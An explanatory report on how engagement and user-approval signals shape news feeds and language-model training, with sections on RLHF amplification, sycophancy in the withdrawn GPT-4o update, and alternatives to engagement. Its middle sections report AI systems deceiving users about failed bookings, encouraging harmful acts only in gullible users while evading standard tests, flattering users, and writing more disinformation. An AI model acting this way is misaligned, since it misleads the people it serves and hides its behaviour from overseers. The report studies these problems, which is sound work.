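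Researchers could get a less certain answer sooner by studying Facebook's news policy. Talaga and colleagues' collection covers the whole period of the policy, and software could score the posts for outrage. If outlets' posts became calmer as reactions fell and angrier again as reactions recovered, the supply argument would be much stronger, though two presidential elections complicate the timing. Revenue records for individual posts would show whether publishers make more of the kinds of posts that have just earned them the most money.

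The most useful experiment on readers would recruit several thousand of the heaviest consumers and last longer than three months. If their beliefs still didn't change, and outlets didn't respond to ranking either, there would be little reason to think that the engagement gap does much harm. If outlets did respond, unchanged beliefs would be less reassuring, because both groups in the experiment would have been reading news that outlets had already altered in response to ranking.

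## What happens when language models are trained on engagement or approval

Training a chatbot on its users' approval can make it more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 partly for that reason. There is less evidence that training on engagement makes a model write more false news. In the most relevant experiment, simulated readers preferred the trained models' posts in all eight versions of the test, but disinformation increased in only three.

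Publishers may or may not change what they write in response to engagement, but training a language model on engagement or approval does change what it writes, because that is the purpose of training. Developers can reinforce the posts or adverts that an audience prefers, or reward a chatbot when its users click thumbs-up or keep talking. They can also choose training text by how popular it was online.

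### How training enlarges a small preference

When developers train a model on a reward, they usually try to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Vosoughi and colleagues used to compare the topics of tweets. Here it measures how much the new model's probabilities for its answers differ from the original model's. β sets how heavily training penalizes this difference, so a larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

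Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to this problem. For each request, the best possible new model gives every answer the probability

new probability = original probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues write 1/β where this formula has β, so a larger β means stronger optimisation in their notation.) Real training only approximates this solution.

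Suppose a model is writing a post about the news and has two equally likely drafts, one based on a questionable source and one on a reliable source. The reward is the natural logarithm of the engagement each draft would get. The questionable draft would get 7% more, like the lowest-rated links in Mosleh and colleagues' comparison of posts by the same person. Training then changes the odds from 1 to 1 to 1.07^(1/β) to 1:

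| β | Odds of the questionable draft | Its probability | Its probability if it started at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 to 1 | 52% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | about 2 to 1 | 66% | 0.20% |
| 0.02 | about 30 to 1 | 97% | 2.9% |

The 7% edge makes almost no difference at β = 1 and decides nearly everything at β = 0.02. It also matters how often the original model would have written the questionable draft. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify if the original model almost never gives the bad answer. A model that starts with one questionable draft in a thousand still writes only about 3% of them at β = 0.02, although that is nearly thirty times as many as before. (β doesn't measure the strength of training by itself, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.)

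Developers can also have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. If each of four answers has an even chance of being questionable, and questionable answers always get a higher reward than reliable ones, the one kept will be questionable 94% of the time. This is true whether the reward is 7% higher or 0.7% higher.

Real drafts differ in more than their sources. A joke or a celebrity's name might add far more than 7%. The effect of training on questionable drafts therefore depends on how common they are among the drafts with the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in how often a behaviour occurs equals the behaviour's covariance with exp(reward/β), divided by Z. When β is small, the exponential gives enormous weight to the few answers with the highest rewards.

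For example, suppose half of a model's drafts are misleading. Accurate drafts always get 100 reactions, while 99% of the misleading ones get 90 and the other 1% get 1,000. Misleading drafts get slightly fewer reactions on average, so training at β = 1 makes them slightly rarer. At β = 0.5, misleading drafts become 1.8 times as likely as accurate ones. At β = 0.1, they become about a hundred million times as likely, because nearly all the probability goes to the 1% that get 1,000 reactions.

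Mosleh and colleagues averaged the logarithms of engagement, which gives viral posts less weight, so their 7% figure could understate the gap that would appear under strong optimisation. But training can favour viral drafts only if the reward model can predict which drafts would go viral, and that may be difficult.

### Posts written for simulated readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come closest to testing this on news. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and had each model write two social media posts about every article. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different biographies, who each commented on the two posts and picked one. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the post most readers picked, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. A second method, text feedback, also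 trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

To test the results, El and Zou used another 1,024 articles. The simulated readers chose between posts by the trained model and the original one, and GPT-4o checked the posts for disinformation. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with readers defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of biographies:

| Readers | Model | Method | Contests won against the original | Relative change in disinformation |
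|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | Imitation only | 55.4% | +139% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | +189% |
| Biographies | Llama | Imitation only | 52.8% | −15% |
| Biographies | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | −29% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Imitation only | 52.4% | −12% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Text feedback | 55.7% | +77% |
| Demographics | Llama | Imitation only | 55.1% | −25% |
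| Demographics | Llama | Text feedback | 55.8% | −3% |

In their summary, El and Zou highlight a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. Those figures come only from Qwen with text feedback and biographical readers. "Engagement" here means winning a vote between two posts. The disinformation rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to about 49 out of 1,024. With the same readers and method, Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so a model can evidently become more appealing without becoming less accurate.

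One of El and Zou's examples suggests how errors can arise. An article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The original model's post gave no figure, the model trained by imitation correctly gave 78, and the one trained with text feedback gave 80. Added details probably make a post more vivid, but each one could be wrong. The simulated readers were unlikely to notice errors because they saw the posts but not the article. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might know more and penalise fabrications.

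Style changed more consistently than accuracy. El and Zou also trained the models to write campaign messages for congressional candidates, and populist rhetoric increased by 6% to 25% in all eight versions of the test. Disinformation rose by about a quarter with the biographical readers but did not rise on average with the demographic ones. This fits the evidence from real feeds that slant and outrage attract engagement whether or not a story is true.

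El and Zou checked their simulation against real people on one task, writing product descriptions. In 925 comparisons, people chose the trained Llama model's description 56.2% of the time, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. That supports the use of simulated shoppers, but El and Zou didn't check the social media posts this way. They also labelled 20 of the posts by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on whether 18 of them contained disinformation. That much disagreement would be acceptable for a common behaviour, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty when the rates being compared are 2% and 5%.

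Developers may soon be able to use simulated readers based on real ones. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how a particular user will react to a particular item, including the text of any comment. Its developers started from 636 million reactions by 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform, and they use the model's predictions as a reward source. A simulator like this should be more realistic than one based on invented biographies, but it would also reproduce any engagement gap between questionable and reliable sources in the original reactions.

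### Rewarding a chatbot with its users' ratings

OpenAI has already had trouble with users' ratings in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

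OpenAI trains its models on a combination of rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, and that users like. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

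This is direct evidence from real chatbot users, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed. At the time, its pre-launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI also had two other sources of information. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users. Because the trial measured approval, it was likely to miss the problem that the new reward had helped to cause, which was that the model had become too inclined to seek approval.

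In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced more extreme behaviour in a simulation. They started with a version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it on ratings from simulated users until the ratings stopped improving. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In a setting that resembled therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users gave encouragement high ratings.

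Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of the users were gullible and dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

Such a small minority is enough partly because the formula for the best possible model applies to each request separately. If the model can infer from a conversation what kind of person it is talking to, the preferences of the other 98% needn't affect what it tells the 2%. A reward that pools everyone's clicks can therefore produce a model that behaves differently with different people instead of compromising between their tastes, and this is harder to detect. Williams and colleagues found that when 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored the same as the original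 on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead.

Language models played all the users in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues describe the setting in which users ask for advice about risky actions as unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give this kind of feedback. That seems plausible. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and their comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found ChatGPT's flattery irritating or worrying, but people who were isolated or dealing with trauma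 often wanted affirmation. The study didn't examine how these users rated ChatGPT's answers.

### A chatbot built to be engaging

Meta has been more open about pursuing engagement. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version released after the public launch in July 2024, they spent a week comparing users randomly assigned to the new model with users of the old one. They measured "breadth", which reflects how regularly people used the chatbot, and "depth", the amount of engagement among those who used it. Seven of the eight versions increased both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

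The main reward came from trained annotators rather than users. Meta trained the annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies, and the researchers built a reward model from their choices. To help select training examples, the researchers used real users' behaviour to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would react with a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found these signals noisy and consider it an open question how to use them well in reinforcement learning.

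The version that failed, the twelfth, is a good example of Goodhart's law. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But when real users talked to it, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had also started to use far more emojis. Optimizing harder for the reward model's score, a proxy for engagement, had produced replies that scored higher but didn't increase engagement.

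The successful versions became more cheerful. Between the first version and the last, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became less common. Nie and colleagues tracked twelve measures of the responses across versions, including tone, length, refusals and obedience to instructions. None measured agreement with false claims, so we can't tell whether the chatbot became more pleasant to talk to or more flattering.

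The seventh version did worse than the model it came from on standard tests, for example scoring 50.5% instead of 68.0% on difficult mathematics problems. The drop is probably a general side effect of specialising a model in social chat. It can't have come from training on the public's reactions, because that version was made before the public launch.

Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate, even when the training doesn't reward engagement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be more empathetic while keeping the same content, then trained five models to imitate them. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When users stated a false belief along with their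 question, the trained models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than those of the original models.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained two models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as before or better, so the warmth seems to be responsible for the lower accuracy. If users reward warmth, a developer who trains on their ratings could get a less accurate model even if no user prefers false answers. A taste for outrage can favour questionable news sources in a similar way.

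### How strongly people prefer agreement

A common explanation for sycophancy is that the people who compare answers for AI developers prefer the ones that agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this on three public collections of such comparisons. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human graders' in about 92% of test cases.

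| Collection | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement is weak, and it often appears where agreement is right, such as when the user has stated a fact correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the idea that people's choices simply teach models to flatter.

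The results for Chatbot Arena are less reassuring. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena users ask their own questions and vote for the answer they like, so its data is probably the most similar of the three to thumbs-up clicks.

A weak preference can also have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. Under the usual formula for turning choices into rewards, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.35. If two answers were equally likely before training and differed only in agreeableness, training with β = 0.1 would make the more agreeable one about 35 times as likely as the other. Real answers differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't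 train models on these collections, so the actual effect is unknown. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that learned rewards often favoured agreement with false beliefs, and that this predicted the direction in which training changed a model's behaviour.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge in place of human ratings. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and used another model to help write two sets of grading instructions for each, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with instructions that emphasised the values and 36.9% with instructions that emphasised their opposites. This gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3 points. But the researchers had chosen values that were likely to encourage sycophancy. When they tested 20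 randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it.

Some sycophancy is unrelated to the reward. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. So when a chatbot that remembers its users becomes more agreeable, ratings may be only part of the cause.

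### Popular posts as training text

A developer could also use engagement much earlier in training, by choosing popular text for the model to learn from. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested this with Twitter posts. Their "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Their control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. They further trained four small models on about 1.2 million tokens of either junk or control posts, then gave every model the same short training in following instructions.

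When it reasoned step by step, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 77.2% of a set of difficult school science questions before the experiment, 72.1% after training on the control posts, and 57.2% after training on the junk. Mixtures of the two gave results in between. In most of the wrong answers, the model had skipped some or all of the reasoning. Further training on ordinary instructions helped, but didn't restore the original score.

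Short posts might teach a model to answer briefly without thinking, so Xing and colleagues also tested popularity and length separately. Training on posts chosen by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points relative to its control group, and training on posts chosen by length alone lowered it by 10. Length had a larger effect than popularity on understanding long texts and refusing harmful requests. It is unclear why training on popular posts harms the model, since popularity was only weakly related to length or to the quality of the writing.

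Xing and colleagues tested reasoning, understanding of long texts, safety and personality, so their experiment doesn't show that popular text makes a model treat false news as true or repeat it. Their method is also far from how developers build large models, which are trained on trillions of tokens of many kinds. A final round of training on tweets alone is a much stronger intervention than including a few popular tweets in a huge collection.

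Whether a popularity filter would admit more questionable news depends on how the developer measured popularity, just as the engagement gap depends on the measure of engagement. Ranking posts by engagement per follower would probably admit more of it than a threshold such as 500 reactions, which favours large accounts. Even a threshold could favour questionable outlets in some collections, such as the one covering American publishers on X.

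### From news feeds to chatbots

None of these experiments trained a model on real people's reactions to news and then measured whether it wrote more misinformation. The expectation that it would is based on an analogy with what people do on social media. The direct evidence from real users is about flattery in ChatGPT and time spent with Meta's characters, while the evidence on disinformation comes from simulated readers.

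The roughly tenfold gap in engagement per follower on X doesn't apply to a chatbot, which has no followers who chose it for its conspiracy theories. The 7% difference in engagement between questionable and reliable links posted by the same person is more relevant, as is the appeal of outrage.

People also have different reasons for sharing a post and for rating an answer. Someone might share an infuriating story to show their friends whose side they are on, but ratings are normally private, so they don't have that motive when they rate advice about their tax return. Mistakes may also lower private ratings when they wouldn't reduce likes, since a person who follows a wrong recipe will probably find out. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

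This protection works only if the user notices the mistake, as the false ticket bookings show. Training on ratings might therefore improve answers that users can check but barely improve, or even worsen, those they can't. Most people can't check a report about a distant war or a vaccine trial, so news may be one of the subjects where ratings are the least reliable guide to accuracy.

Because a language model can write new posts, the problem could be larger or smaller than it is in a feed. If training rewards a false story, the model can produce many variations on it, but it can also write an accurate post in a style people like. Llama seems to have done roughly this for El and Zou's simulated readers, and the AI-rewritten headlines in Trattner's study also held people's interest. If readers mainly want vividness and warmth, a developer who also rewards accuracy may lose little engagement.

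### What developers say they use

OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of several rewards in training. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, the company said it would revise how it used feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't say how it would measure that satisfaction. Return visits, for example, would still be a measure of engagement, and users might keep returning to a chatbot because it flatters them.

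For the 2024 and 2025 models that Meta describes, annotators judged how engaging replies were, and users' behaviour helped to select training examples. The user signals that Nie and colleagues list are all reactions inside a chat. Neither company describes rewarding a model for likes on posts it has written, the closest equivalent to training on engagement with news. Outside developers can do this themselves. El and Zou report that OpenAI's service for customising models rejected their election task, but they found no comparable restriction on training models to attract engagement on social media.

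Engagement can also shape a model when it isn't part of any reward. Meta's researchers switched to a different reinforcement learning method after the new method increased breadth by 1.5% in a trial. OpenAI looks at ratings and usage patterns in small trials before deciding whether to launch a model. Choosing between a few candidates is much weaker optimisation than thousands of training steps, but it can favour the same qualities, and it wouldn't appear in a list of a company's rewards.

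## Ways to correct or replace engagement as a training signal

Adjusting engagement for audience and exposure would probably remove most of the gap between questionable and reliable sources, but not the part that comes from the content. To remove that part, developers need another signal, such as ratings of sources, people's stated preferences or a separate check on accuracy. Platforms and researchers have tried several of these signals on real feeds. The benefits were modest, and the effects on how much people used the service were small.

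### Comparing reactions with what an audience normally gives

A developer who rewards a language model for reactions per follower will teach it to imitate accounts with keen followers. A better reward would compare a post's reactions with the number one would expect from the people who saw it:

adjusted reward = ln(reactions ÷ expected reactions)

expected reactions = views × the viewers' usual reaction rate

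The usual reaction rate is the share of all the posts they see that these viewers react to, and ln is the natural logarithm. A post that does exactly as well as expected gets a reward of zero. Take two invented posts:

| | Questionable account | Reliable account |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Views of the post | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Viewers' usual reaction rate | 2% | 1% |
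| Expected reactions | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Actual reactions | 2,140 | 2,000 |
| Reactions per 1,000 followers | 21.4 | 2 |
| Adjusted reward | 0.07 | 0 |

The questionable post gets 10.7 times as much engagement per follower as the reliable one. It gets 5 times the views per follower, its viewers react twice as often to everything they see, and the post itself does 7% better than expected (5 × 2 × 1.07 = 10.7). The adjustment removes the first two factors and leaves the 7%. Those two factors are similar to the SIMODS figures for X, although nobody has shown that the second factor there is entirely due to audiences that react more to everything.

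Suppose a developer used the logarithm of engagement per follower as the reward and set β, which holds the model close to its original behaviour, to 0.1. Training would multiply the odds of the questionable post by about 20 billion. With the adjusted reward, the odds would only double, though stronger optimisation could still turn the remaining 7% gap into a large preference.

An author's average is a poor choice for the expected number of reactions, because if the author mostly posts questionable links, the average already includes those links' advantage. For Anna and Ben, who each got 7% more reactions to their questionable links, dividing each post's reactions by its author's average would shrink the measured advantage to about 2.5%. Comparing pairs of posts by the same author avoids this error but leaves out authors who post only one kind of link.

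Adjusting for the author also removes information a developer may want to keep. A newsroom whose reporting is always good gets no credit for it, because the good reporting is part of its baseline. The method is therefore better suited to teaching a language model what to write than to choosing posts for a feed, where it helps to know that a reader likes a particular author. It also does not remove the appeal of outrage, which is a feature of the post rather than the author.

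Platforms have the data for this correction, but outside researchers often don't. Mosleh and colleagues had to leave out YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook because those sites don't let researchers collect individuals' posts. No platform seems to have published a trial of such a reward. The closest field test used a cruder way to limit the influence of the most active people, ranking "super-posters" lower in the feed. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the test feed reduced exposure to toxic content over two months while people enjoyed the platform as much as before. The feed also favoured constructive dialogue and made toxic posts less likely to appear, so we can't tell how much ranking super-posters lower contributed.

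### Adding a rating of the source

A feed can take reliability into account directly by adding a term to its formula:

score = ln(predicted engagement) + λ × source quality.

Suppose that quality runs from 0 for Infowars to 1 for Reuters, and that people are 7% more likely to react to an Infowars post than to a Reuters post. A λ of 0.07 is enough to cancel that advantage. A developer who instead tried to cancel the tenfold gap in engagement per follower would choose a λ of 2.3, which would rank a Reuters post above an Infowars post that people were nine times as likely to react to. A platform that measures the gap badly could therefore intervene far more heavily than it needs to.

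Facebook's rating of this kind, called "news ecosystem quality", typically plays only a minor role in ranking, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook reveals algorithm changes that prioritize ‘authoritative’ news outlets* (2020). Several days after the 2020 American election, while votes were still being counted, Facebook gave it more weight. Traffic from Facebook rose for CNN, NPR and the New York Times and fell for the partisan sites Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, according to the Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*. Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, but Facebook said the change had always been temporary and reversed it.

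*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* found the 24% fall in untrustworthy sources' share of news views during this period. It analysed views of more than a thousand news sources and got similar results with two sets of ratings. However, the new weight was only one of Facebook's 63 emergency changes, and the company hasn't disclosed when most of them took effect. A separate analysis of browsing by 1.3 million Americans, summarised by Talaga and colleagues, found fewer daily visits to low-quality publishers after the change but little effect on those publishers' monthly traffic.

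Adding quality terms to a ranking formula seems to reduce engagement only slightly, and the loss may not last. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from a workshop of 18 experts and from leaked company documents. Facebook users given a feed with fewer quality terms viewed about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active after two years. YouTube's watch time was down 0.5% three weeks after it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, but had more than recovered after three months. The quality terms that mattered most in the Facebook test targeted clickbait and sites full of adverts, so ratings of news sources might not have the same effect.

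The case for rating sources rather than posts is that a few accounts spread much of the misinformation and tend to keep doing it. Science Feedback cites modelling by DeVerna and colleagues in which removing 100 accounts would have halved the low-credibility content on Twitter. It also cites the European Commission's election guidelines, which suggest that feeds give less prominence to election posts from accounts that have repeatedly spread disinformation. But this approach doesn't cover unrated sources, and Li and Gao could label only a small fraction of their election tweets.

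A quality term also distorts the engagement data that the platform then collects. Suppose a post needs 10 points to appear in a feed, and reliable sources get a bonus of 3. Reliable posts then need only 7 points of predicted engagement, while questionable posts still need 10, so the questionable posts that people see will be unusually engaging. Cunningham and colleagues warn against inferring the relationship between quality and engagement directly from the posts such a feed has shown. A language model trained on that feed's data could learn an exaggerated engagement gap.

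### Asking people what they want to see

People sometimes react to posts they would rather not have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in the feed ranked by engagement and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like them. The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

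| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see similar tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see similar tweets, political only | −0.18 |

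All of these differences are statistically significant. Users slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological feed's.

Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This timeline was happier and less angry, sad or anxious than the engagement feed. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Users saw less hostility towards their own side and about as much towards their opponents as in the engagement feed, and their opinions of the two sides didn't differ significantly from those after the engagement feed. A variation that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets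 greatly reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side.

Nobody used these timelines as a real feed. Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranker. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. More importantly for questionable news, the study didn't rate the accuracy of the tweets. Someone who trusts a questionable outlet may want more of it, so asking people what they want could remove outrage they regret clicking on but still leave in falsehoods they believe.

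Some evidence suggests that asking users about posts helps with misinformation too. Cunningham and colleagues report a 15-day test in 2020 in which Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people were likely to call them "worth your time". Views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Few people answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict the answers. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers. Answers also depend on the wording of the question. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A platform that picks its questions this way is partly using its own idea of quality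 and presenting it as its users' opinion.

Developers could instead keep the kinds of engagement that best match what people say they value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked American X users about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then calculated how closely the posts each person reacted to matched that person's values:

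| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

These are average rank correlations, so 1 would be a perfect match. Replies matched worst, perhaps because people reply to argue. That is a problem for rules that favour replies, such as Li and Gao's threshold gate. But Epstein and colleagues had only 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of reactions. Agreement with someone's values also doesn't imply accuracy, because a person can repost a false story that expresses their values.

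### Approval from people who usually disagree

Ranking by cross-group approval, often called bridging, favours posts that appeal to people on opposing sides. Suppose 60% of one party's supporters and 2% of the other's approve of one post, while 25% of each party's supporters approve of another. If the parties are equally large, the first post has the higher average approval (31%). But if the score is the square root of the product of the two rates, a post needs substantial approval from both parties to score well, so the first post gets 11% and the second gets 25%.

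Facebook found in 2020 that comments with engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher in quality, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Twitter used a similar rule to choose which fact-checking notes to display, and its researchers found that these notes were more helpful and better at correcting false information.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest field test of such feeds. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. One group saw the normal feeds, and each of the others saw one of five alternatives. In the "diverse approval" feed, a language model replaced political posts with ones it predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. This feed therefore tested predicted rather than actual approval.

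Across the five alternatives, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's normal feed may not even be the best one for keeping people there.

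The diverse approval feed did less well than these averages suggest. Its effect on hostility was in the same direction but not statistically significant, and it was the only alternative feed that reduced time on X. Only two feeds had significant effects on hostility. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (−0.042), and the other added news from 95 credible outlets (−0.044).

The added news is also a test of favouring reliable sources. It made up at most 15% of the feed and had no significant effect on how much people knew about the news. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations. All these effects might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed. Publishers would then have a reason to adapt, and the change would also apply on phones, where the extension couldn't alter what people saw.

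Cross-party approval is a poor test of truth for claims that aren't political. Supporters of both parties might like a post claiming that lemon detoxifies the body, for example. An accurate report that embarrasses one party would also probably score badly.

### Grading accuracy separately

A chatbot developer can have a grader judge each answer's accuracy and keep users' ratings as a separate, limited part of the reward:

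reward = accuracy + w × rating.

If both scores run from 0 to 1 and *w* is 0.2, users' approval can make up for at most 0.2 points of accuracy. An answer that scores 0.5 for accuracy can't beat one that scores 0.8, however much people like it. The limit disappears if the developer replaces the rating with the logarithm of reactions, which has no maximum. Enough reactions could then make up for any error, much as likes can make up for missing replies in X's formula. A firm limit on the weight of users' clicks might also have helped OpenAI avoid the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

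The method depends on an accurate grader, because training will push the model toward errors the grader misses. Suppose half of a model's drafts are false, the grader passes one false draft in ten, and false drafts always get the higher rating. If the developer generates four drafts and keeps the highest-rated one that passes, it has a 19% chance of being false. With 64 drafts, the chance is 96%. A grader that seems accurate in ordinary use can therefore fail when the developer selects from many drafts. Checking claims about recent events is also slow and expensive, because often nobody has established the facts yet.

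Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more ambitious change, in which AI companies would offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being, measured by outcomes such as less regret, progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. They acknowledge that these outcomes appear late and are hard to observe, so it is difficult to tell which answers contributed to them. The paper argues for such a mode but does not test one. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on reactions to news with and without a separate accuracy grade, which would be the most direct test of this approach.

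Developers also need separate tests for sensitive topics, because a serious problem in one topic may barely change the average. If 5% of questions are about health and the error rate on them doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point. An overall result can even be wrong for a particular topic, as with the Twitter users who preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall but not its political ones.

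Several participants in the workshop Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that quality and engagement conflict more on political and health posts. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health posts differently. These reports rely mostly on unpublished company data and use the companies' own quality scores, so they don't establish that the gap between news sources is wider on these topics, but they are a good reason for a developer to check whether it is.

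### What engagement does well

No alternative signal is as abundant as engagement. Users of X write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. No team of editors could sort that many posts for each reader. Explicit feedback is much scarcer than engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that people on Facebook used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones, and that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users change settings that affect ranking.

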